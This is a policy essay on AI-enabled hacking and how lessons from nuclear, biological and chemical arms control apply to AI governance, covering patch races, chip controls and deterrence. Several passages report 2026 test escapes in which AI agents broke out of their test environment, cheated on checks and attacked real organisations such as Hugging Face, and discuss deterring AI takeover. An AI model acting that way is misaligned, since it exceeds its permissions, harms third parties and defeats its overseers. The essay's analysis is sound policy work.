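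Shevlane and Dafoe's factors include whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would discover the knowledge anyway. How long a defence takes to reach everyone matters as much. These factors vary widely, even within AI.

| What becomes public | Would attackers get it anyway? | Is there a repair? | How fast can it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a web browser | Often | Usually | Days to weeks |
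| A flaw in old hospital equipment | Often | Sometimes | Years |
| A way to make a virus more dangerous | Only with skill and a laboratory | Perhaps a vaccine | Months to years |
| A trick that defeats a model's safeguards | Probably | A new filter or more training | Hours on the developer's servers; never to all downloaded copies |
| The weights of a model that hacks well | Within months, from another open model | Only flaw by flaw | As fast as each system's owner acts |

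The weights are the hardest case to judge because they are less like a piece of knowledge than a machine for producing it. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, as a reassuring precedent. Fuzzers have found flaws better than people for years and anyone can download one, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. This is encouraging about finding flaws, but an agent can also break into a company and copy its files, which a fuzzer does not do. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

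### A race between two periods

A developer can tilt the balance by letting defenders use a new model before anyone else. This helps if defenders can find, fix and install before attackers get the same ability. Suppose attackers have to wait *W* days for that ability, because the best open model is that far behind. Defenders take *F* days to find a flaw and write the fix, and after that, half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every *h* days. The share still exposed when attackers catch up is

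2^(−(*W* − *F*)/*h*).

If the gap is about six months (180 days) and finding and fixing the flaws takes 60 days, 120 days remain. The share of exposed machines halves every 30 days, so it halves four times in that period. The exponent is therefore −4, and about 6% of machines are still exposed when the gap ends. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions.

| Attackers' wait (*W*) | Finding and fixing (*F*) | Time for half to install (*h*) | Still exposed |
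|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 60 days | 30 days | 6% |
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 50% |
| 180 days | 10 days | 30 days | 2% |
| 180 days | 60 days | 365 days | 80% |
| 180 days | 10 days | 365 days | 72% |

If attackers wait half as long, the exposure is eight times greater. Using AI to find and fix flaws six times faster greatly helps people whose machines update themselves, but does little for a hospital whose scanners are updated only when an engineer visits. AI speeds up installing updates less than any other step, so that step deserves more of the money. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that automated attacks will expose old systems tied to critical infrastructure that have so far been safe partly because few attackers bothered to learn how they work.

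The calculation is too favorable to defenders because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI has already used an open model to turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw soon after its fix comes out, when hardly anyone has installed it. A state with its own strong model, or a thief who has stolen one, does not have to wait at all. Hurrying is also risky. Zvi reported another rise in cyber incidents in mid-November, most of which came with assurances that AI had overloaded a system or that a rushed update had crashed it.

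### Project Glasswing, PHP and the cryptography warning

In April 2026, Anthropic tried early access on a large scale through Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their software while keeping it from the public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This is awkward for a defensive programme because defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, although a working attack does help them decide which suspected flaws to repair first.

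The head start was short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A comparable open model followed about five months after Glasswing began. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient, and want the same help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Installation is also likely to be slowest in those places.

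Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, reported two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reported that the fixes came out on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

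The defenders seem to have won, though break-ins can go unnoticed for months. A head start of days instead of months seems to have been enough because the fix came quickly and some large organisations were willing to restrict access to their systems while they installed it. Small shop owners, who may not know that their websites run on PHP, had neither the warning nor the staff to do the same.

Cryptography poses the same problem on a longer timescale. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December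 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, considered the discovery new and valid. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Unusually, the fix existed before anyone knew of the flaw. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Nearly all the remaining work is installing these standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, and three days before the announcement the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up theirs. Organisations with older equipment will probably need years. If the weaknesses affect the secrecy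 of messages, switching will protect only future messages, since an eavesdropper may already have recorded the old ones.

Telling the government first and the public later, without revealing the method, was a sensible compromise. Saying nothing would have given people no reason to change their systems quickly, while publishing full details would have helped attackers years before the last system was changed. But other researchers can learn from even a bare announcement that there is something to find. Two companies found the method separately, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's test of independent discovery, it may not stay secret for long.

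### How far good practice goes

The best evidence for resilience is the National Cyber Security Centre's judgement that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. If that is right, most organisations can protect themselves with measures they already know about, such as installing updates promptly and limiting what each account can access.

The agency's judgement covers only the attacks it saw, and the most skilled intruders are the least likely to be in its sample. The judgement is also hypothetical. WannaCry still spread widely through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. The practice network that OpenAI's models took over in AISI's December tests was not badly protected, although nobody was defending it at the time. If open models stay about half a year behind on hacking, the agency may have to revise its view by the summer of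 2027.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments neglect resilience, even when they agree with it, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and industries. In contrast, a single order can restrict an AI company, and it puts the burden on the company that created the risk, which many people find satisfying.

### Vaccines and early warning

Health authorities have long planned for containment to fail, since most dangerous microbes do not come from laboratories. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that vaccines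 prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in the following year, or nearly 20 million counting all excess deaths.

Covid-19 vaccines, like software fixes, were quicker to design than to test and distribute. Testing took most of 2020, and people in many poor countries waited another year for a dose. An emergency update for a web server needs only hours of testing and costs nothing to copy, which gives computer defenders a large advantage. But a vaccine gives at least partial protection against later versions of the same virus, while an attacker whose method stops working can ask an AI model for a different one.

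Disease surveillance lets a response begin sooner. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and the World Health Organization named it two days later. Laboratories can also find a virus in sewage before many patients see a doctor. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar early warning systems for AI, along with a duty to report harmful events. These measures would have been useful in May 2026, when the first of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and nobody outside the company knew.

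### Could deterrence work?

No country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so nuclear powers rely on the threat of retaliation. The threat works only if the victim can tell who attacked, the attacker has something to lose, and the attacker believes it will be safe if it holds back. A missile launch meets the first condition well because satellites can detect where the missile was launched.

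People who act anonymously online are often hard to deter. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack, and in 2018 it charged a North Korean programmer whom it had no way to arrest. A developer's account records can identify some users of a hosted model, but resellers and stolen access keys make users harder to trace, and someone who runs an open model at home leaves no such records. Criminal law still deters people who want to spend the proceeds of their crimes or travel abroad.

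It is less clear that threats would deter an AI system. Shutdown punishes a system only if it prefers to keep running, and the experiments on shutdown give weak evidence that any current model does. A model that expected its developer to replace it next month anyway would have little to lose. If a model had copies elsewhere, punishing one copy might not matter to the others.

Gruetzemacher proposes a different kind of deterrence, in which strong defences make the success of a takeover so uncertain that a hostile system does not try. This assumes the system weighs its chances carefully, which the agents of 2026 did not do reliably. The prospect of a further check did not deter OpenAI's agents from cheating, and it was part of the reason they attacked Hugging Face.

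The defences Gruetzemacher recommends are worth having even if they never deter anything. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would reduce the harm from an attack or from a deliberate shutdown of networks. Leaders who know the country can get through a week without the internet are more likely to order the shutdown in time.

Deterrence between states is more plausible, because large data centres can be located. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that each major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and that knowing this would keep all of them from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. For the threat to work, each side has to judge from outside how far a rival's software has progressed and what point it must not pass. This is harder than counting missile silos was, and a mistake could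 start the conflict that the threat is supposed to prevent.

AI developers are the easiest party to deter, because they can be identified and located, and they have money to lose. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that lawmakers should make this clear. A developer that expected to be liable for its agent's break-in would have had good reason to check its test environment first. Liability would be less effective against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

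## Nuclear, biological, chemical and software controls compared with those available for AI

Governments tried hard to restrict both nuclear weapons and strong encryption. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but anyone with an internet connection can get strong encryption. Much of the difference is physical, because a bomb needs several kilograms of a material that is very hard to make, while an encryption program needs only a computer.

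Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by asking whether each poses serious risks, is dual-use, takes great resources to compete in, and depends on physical things that governments can control. Only nuclear technology met all four criteria. The table below starts from that comparison but uses short descriptions instead of ratings, replaces the internet with cyber tools, and adds chemicals and AI, which Vermeer did not rate.

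| Technology | Scarce physical input | Ease of copying | Spreads or acts by itself | Telling civil from military use | Main developers | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Hard | No | Hard at fuel plants, easier at reactors | Governments | Strong |
| Biological | Little, apart from some samples and made-to-order DNA | Easy for a skilled person with a live sample | Yes, if contagious | Hard | Universities, companies, some governments | Strong on weapons, weak on research |
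| Chemical | Some ingredients | Hard in large amounts | No | Hard | Companies, some governments | Strong |
| Encryption and cyber tools | None | Very easy | Worms do, encryption does not | Hard | Companies, individuals, spy agencies | Weak |
| AI | Advanced chips, for training and large-scale use | Very easy for anyone with the weights | Acts by itself, but has spread by itself only in tests | Very hard | Companies | Disputed |

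### Disputed entries

Vermeer classified genetic engineering as not dual-use, but explained that this classification reflected policy in 1975 and treated biological weapons as a separate technology. That separation is hard to maintain now that software for designing useful proteins can also disguise dangerous ones from DNA suppliers. Vermeer also recorded no security risk for the internet, because its early developers foresaw none. After WannaCry and NotPetya, cyber tools are a more useful comparison for AI than the internet as its early developers saw it.

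Sources disagree most about the nuclear entry on civil and military use. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes a sharp line between the two, because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes them as hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

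Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Raising that share to the 4% or 5% that most power reactors use takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, a typical level for weapons. A country with its own enrichment plant could therefore be close to having bomb material, while one that buys its fuel abroad is fairly easy to check.

The entry for AI acting by itself is based on the 2026 test escapes, in which agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are also relevant to the last column. In 2024 Vermeer thought that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones. Governments now have real break-ins to study, and few people can still doubt that agents can attack computers. Experts still disagree about whether a system could permanently escape human control.

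### What kept nuclear weapons rare

President John F. Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

Scarce material contributed more to nuclear control than secrecy did. Soviet spies obtained the American bomb design, and a leaked secret cannot be taken back. Governments therefore concentrated on things they could find and count, such as enriched uranium, test explosions and missiles. Very few countries could make the material for a bomb in the early decades, which also kept the number of parties to any agreement small.

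Even so, the first attempt at international control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to historical work cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The superpowers agreed on controls only after each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

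The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in exchange could get help with civil nuclear power. Besides counting nuclear material, inspectors can look for traces of secret work. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

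The treaty has had serious failures. In the 1980s Iraq secretly pursued a bomb while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Vermeer also thinks that Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civil nuclear technology, probably helped weapons spread faster, though it produced much of the later system of controls.

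Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, still called the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq, and counted Iran as a success "thus far". In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which suggests that neither government trusted inspections to keep Iran from a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also did little to limit the countries that already had nuclear weapons, whose stockpiles peaked at some 70,000 warheads. Nuclear controls do seem to have greatly slowed the spread of the bomb, though the physical difficulty of making one helped considerably.

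### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked at institutes presented as civilian medical or agricultural centres. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk came from this programme. Western governments learned the programme's true size only when senior scientists defected about a decade later.

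*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) explains why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors and the later chemical weapons treaty does. Armies considered chemical weapons more useful on the battlefield than biological ones, so governments worried more about cheating. Governments tried to add inspections to the biological treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

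Trager believes the treaty is still useful because scientists cannot openly admit to working on biological weapons. This presumably makes it harder to recruit people to work on such weapons and to boast about them. But Trager accepts that nobody can know what governments would have built without it.

Biologists have also restrained themselves, with mixed results. In the early 1970s leading researchers paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Vermeer attributes this success to a small research community and a narrow question about safety. The field was much larger by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. His experiment broke his country's rules, and some colleagues had known about it but did not stop it. A court later sentenced him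 to three years in prison.

In 2023, AI researchers called for a similar pause in an open letter, which asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Developers ignored it, including many who had signed. The Asilomar researchers could each stop their own experiments and agreed on what worried them, whereas AI companies were competing commercially and their staff disagreed about the danger.

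### When inspections reveal too much

An arms-control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps an enemy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this balance is hardest to find when a technology's civil and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and because the technology is so widespread, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

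Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for agreements, where a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widely integrated into other activities. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike but are isolated from most other activities, so an inspector who sees everything in one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. Ships are widely used, but a battleship is easy to recognise, so governments in the 1920s and 1930s could limit their fleets by treaty without inspecting one another's shipyards.

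The history of rockets supports their argument. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so American officials wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the differences between the two kinds of rocket.

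Satellite weapons became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the late 1970s the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. By 1984 the US government thought that inspections thorough enough to verify such a ban might reveal too much about its other space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

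Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes covering 24 military technologies. They rated 23 as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. That count is somewhat generous, because it treats the lack of a treaty limiting motor vehicles as strong support even though governments have had little reason to want one. The rocket and satellite cases are more persuasive because the same two rivals got different results as the technology changed.

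They conclude that attempts to control military AI through agreements "will face insurmountable challenges". The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector would need access to the system's inner workings to tell which it was doing. Governments would fear that this access might expose many other weapons and products. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI in general and concludes that arms control is unlikely to succeed.

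Wide civilian use of a technology does not always prevent inspections. Under the chemical treaty, companies that supply nearly every industry accept visits from international inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this was possible because chemical weapons had only a narrow role in most armed forces, so inspections threatened trade secrets more than military ones, and companies could negotiate limits on what inspectors saw. AI lacks that advantage because armed forces want it for uses ranging from target selection to payroll.

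Governments could instead restrict what countries do with AI, as they have tried to do with hacking. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets, though both kept their hacking tools. Within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that governments can respond to violations of such rules only after the damage is done. A late response may be tolerable when designs are stolen, but not when people irreversibly lose control of an AI system.

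### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

Nuclear controls relied on treaties, inspections, threats and the scarcity of material, so it is hard to tell how much scarcity contributed. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) removes scarcity in a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

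In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the banned physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it independently. After the first explosions, the police would have had to seize glass and batteries and search people's homes. Bostrom describes two possible outcomes, one in which society collapses and a more hopeful one in which people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance.

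In this story, bombs are as destructive as real ones and people are no more violent. The only difference from the real world is that the ingredients are common. That alone makes inspections nearly useless, because the IAEA can monitor the plants that make bomb material, but nobody could monitor every kitchen.

AI is between the two cases. Training a new frontier model requires rare and expensive equipment, but a home computer can run a small downloaded one. The risk then depends on how much harm the downloaded model makes possible. Bostrom points out that the more destructive an act is, the harder it must be to carry out if the world is to stay safe. Civilisation can survive a model that helps thousands of people commit fraud, but it might not survive one that lets thousands start a pandemic, although they would still need materials and a laboratory.

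Bostrom thinks reliable protection against an easily made weapon of mass destruction would require far more preventive policing and global government. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should also look for new dangers. This is a fair objection, since a state able to search every home for a forbidden model could also search for people with forbidden opinions. The objection also gives governments a reason to control AI through its scarce inputs while they remain scarce, because monitoring a few hundred data centres intrudes much less on ordinary people than searching homes.

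### Are chips AI's uranium?

Advanced chips are the best candidate for such an input. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write that the supply depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this concentration will last, but for now a handful of governments have authority over the whole chain.

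Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre using one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that governments register chips, track their sale, check who rents them and require permission for training runs above a set size. They advocate a "pause button" for AI but accept that some of the hardware it needs is not ready.

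The following example shows both the strength of such a limit and how it weakens. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a training run of that size needs

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3,200 chips.

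At $30,000 each, 3,200 chips would cost about $96 million, so the limit on training calculations affects few organisations. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the number of calculations needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls eightfold in two years, and 400 chips costing $12 million could then train a model as good as one that had needed 3,200. Regulators can lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction covers more companies and universities and makes violations easier to hide.

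Uranium is also easier to inspect than chips, which emit no radiation and leave no telltale dust. Bomb makers need new material for every bomb, whereas developers can use the same chips to train many models. Hatz notes a more basic difference, which proponents of chip controls also recognise: released model weights spread without further training, and bombs have no equivalent. Chip controls can therefore be most effective before training begins.

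### The American licensing rule of November 2026

American export controls had kept many advanced chips out of China, but Chinese developers could still train models on the same chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

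The rule could have a noticeable effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which develops the leading open-weight model, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

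If Chinese open models do slow down, software defenders might get more than the three months or so that separated the best open model from the closed ones in December. But the best American open model was only about six months behind, so a rule aimed at Chinese developers cannot lengthen the delay much beyond six months as long as American companies keep publishing their weights.

Enforcement will also be difficult. A data centre's owner has to know who its customers really are, but Chinese companies could rent through subsidiaries or resellers, as some users of closed models already do. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn cited reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They argue that export controls also give the excluded country a strong reason to make its own chips, so the advantage they provide is temporary. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its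 annual defence bill.

The chip rule also differs from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was unequal but gave countries without nuclear weapons something in return for accepting it. The rule offers China nothing and places no safety requirement on American developers, whose agents caused the worst known test escape of 2026. It may slow a rival and delay some open models, but it is a poor basis for an agreement, for much the same reason that the Baruch Plan failed.

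### How fast AI gets cheaper

The price of using AI is falling faster than the price of training it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost

$1,000 ÷ 13² ≈ $6

after two years. The rate varies a great deal between tasks. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, including yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. At the slowest of these rates, the $1,000 task would still cost about $96 after two years.

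Nobody has established that hacking follows the 13-fold trend, but if it did, the cost of taking over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network would fall from the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to about $1. An attacker could then try to break into thousands of companies for a few thousand dollars. Safeguards on hosted models would still apply, but a limit on chips would hardly affect such an attacker, because each attempt would need so little computing power.

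These figures describe the cost of using a model, not of training one. Leading developers, meanwhile, are spending more on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes serving customers as well as training. Developing a new ability first is therefore becoming more expensive, even as existing abilities become cheap. Chip controls can influence who gets a dangerous ability first, but they gradually become less effective at restricting those who come later.

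### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many people who want stronger control of AI take nuclear weapons controls as their model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an international agency like the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general has made a similar proposal. The strongest argument against this comes from Horowitz and Kahn, who describe the nuclear system as an export cartel that works only while its members control an input nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no such input, because chips spread, knowledge is easy to copy and developers profit from making models widely available.

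Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is useful at every level of ability, so there is no single step to prevent. It also has many more peaceful uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They therefore prefer international standards like those for aviation and telecommunications.

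Afina and Lewis make a related argument about inspection. Inspectors can detect a secret nuclear programme from tiny traces of material, and nobody can make a bomb without nuclear material, whereas AI is mostly general-purpose software. They would rather model AI regulation on the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and a gradual release for each product. They wrote in June 2023, before AI agents broke into real companies, that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk. Those break-ins make it harder to treat dangerous AI behaviour as hypothetical, although they were not catastrophes.

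Hatz defends the analogy after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many do not assume that the technologies are alike. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence, and others use nuclear failures as warnings. The Baruch Plan, for example, serves as a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead. The early nuclear years also show that leaders can seriously consider radical measures after a shock, which makes it easier to discuss an international authority over computing power today.

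This defence is sound, but it is not enough to justify an "IAEA for AI". If a comparison is useful even when it shows that a policy would fail, then comparisons with aircraft, medicines or banks may be just as useful. Hatz also selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so the number of works shows only that the analogy is popular. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with successful arms control on eight points and finds AI less favourable on most, though this is one author's qualitative judgement in a working paper.

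Baker answers the critics more directly. In Hatz's summary, he argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Inspectors would not need to understand a model to establish that somebody had used 50,000 chips for three months without permission. Checking chips would also avoid much of the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, provided it revealed little about what the chips were doing.

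The critics seem right about AI as a whole, but Baker's approach seems promising for the largest training runs, which need scarce equipment and which few organisations can afford. An agreement covering only those runs would leave most companies and nearly all users unaffected. However, it would not cover existing models, and the United States and China would have to want it at the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima and six years after the Cuban missile crisis. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Ho and colleagues found, the computing needed for a given ability would fall about 500-fold during a delay of even six years, and chips might no longer be scarce enough for such an agreement to work.
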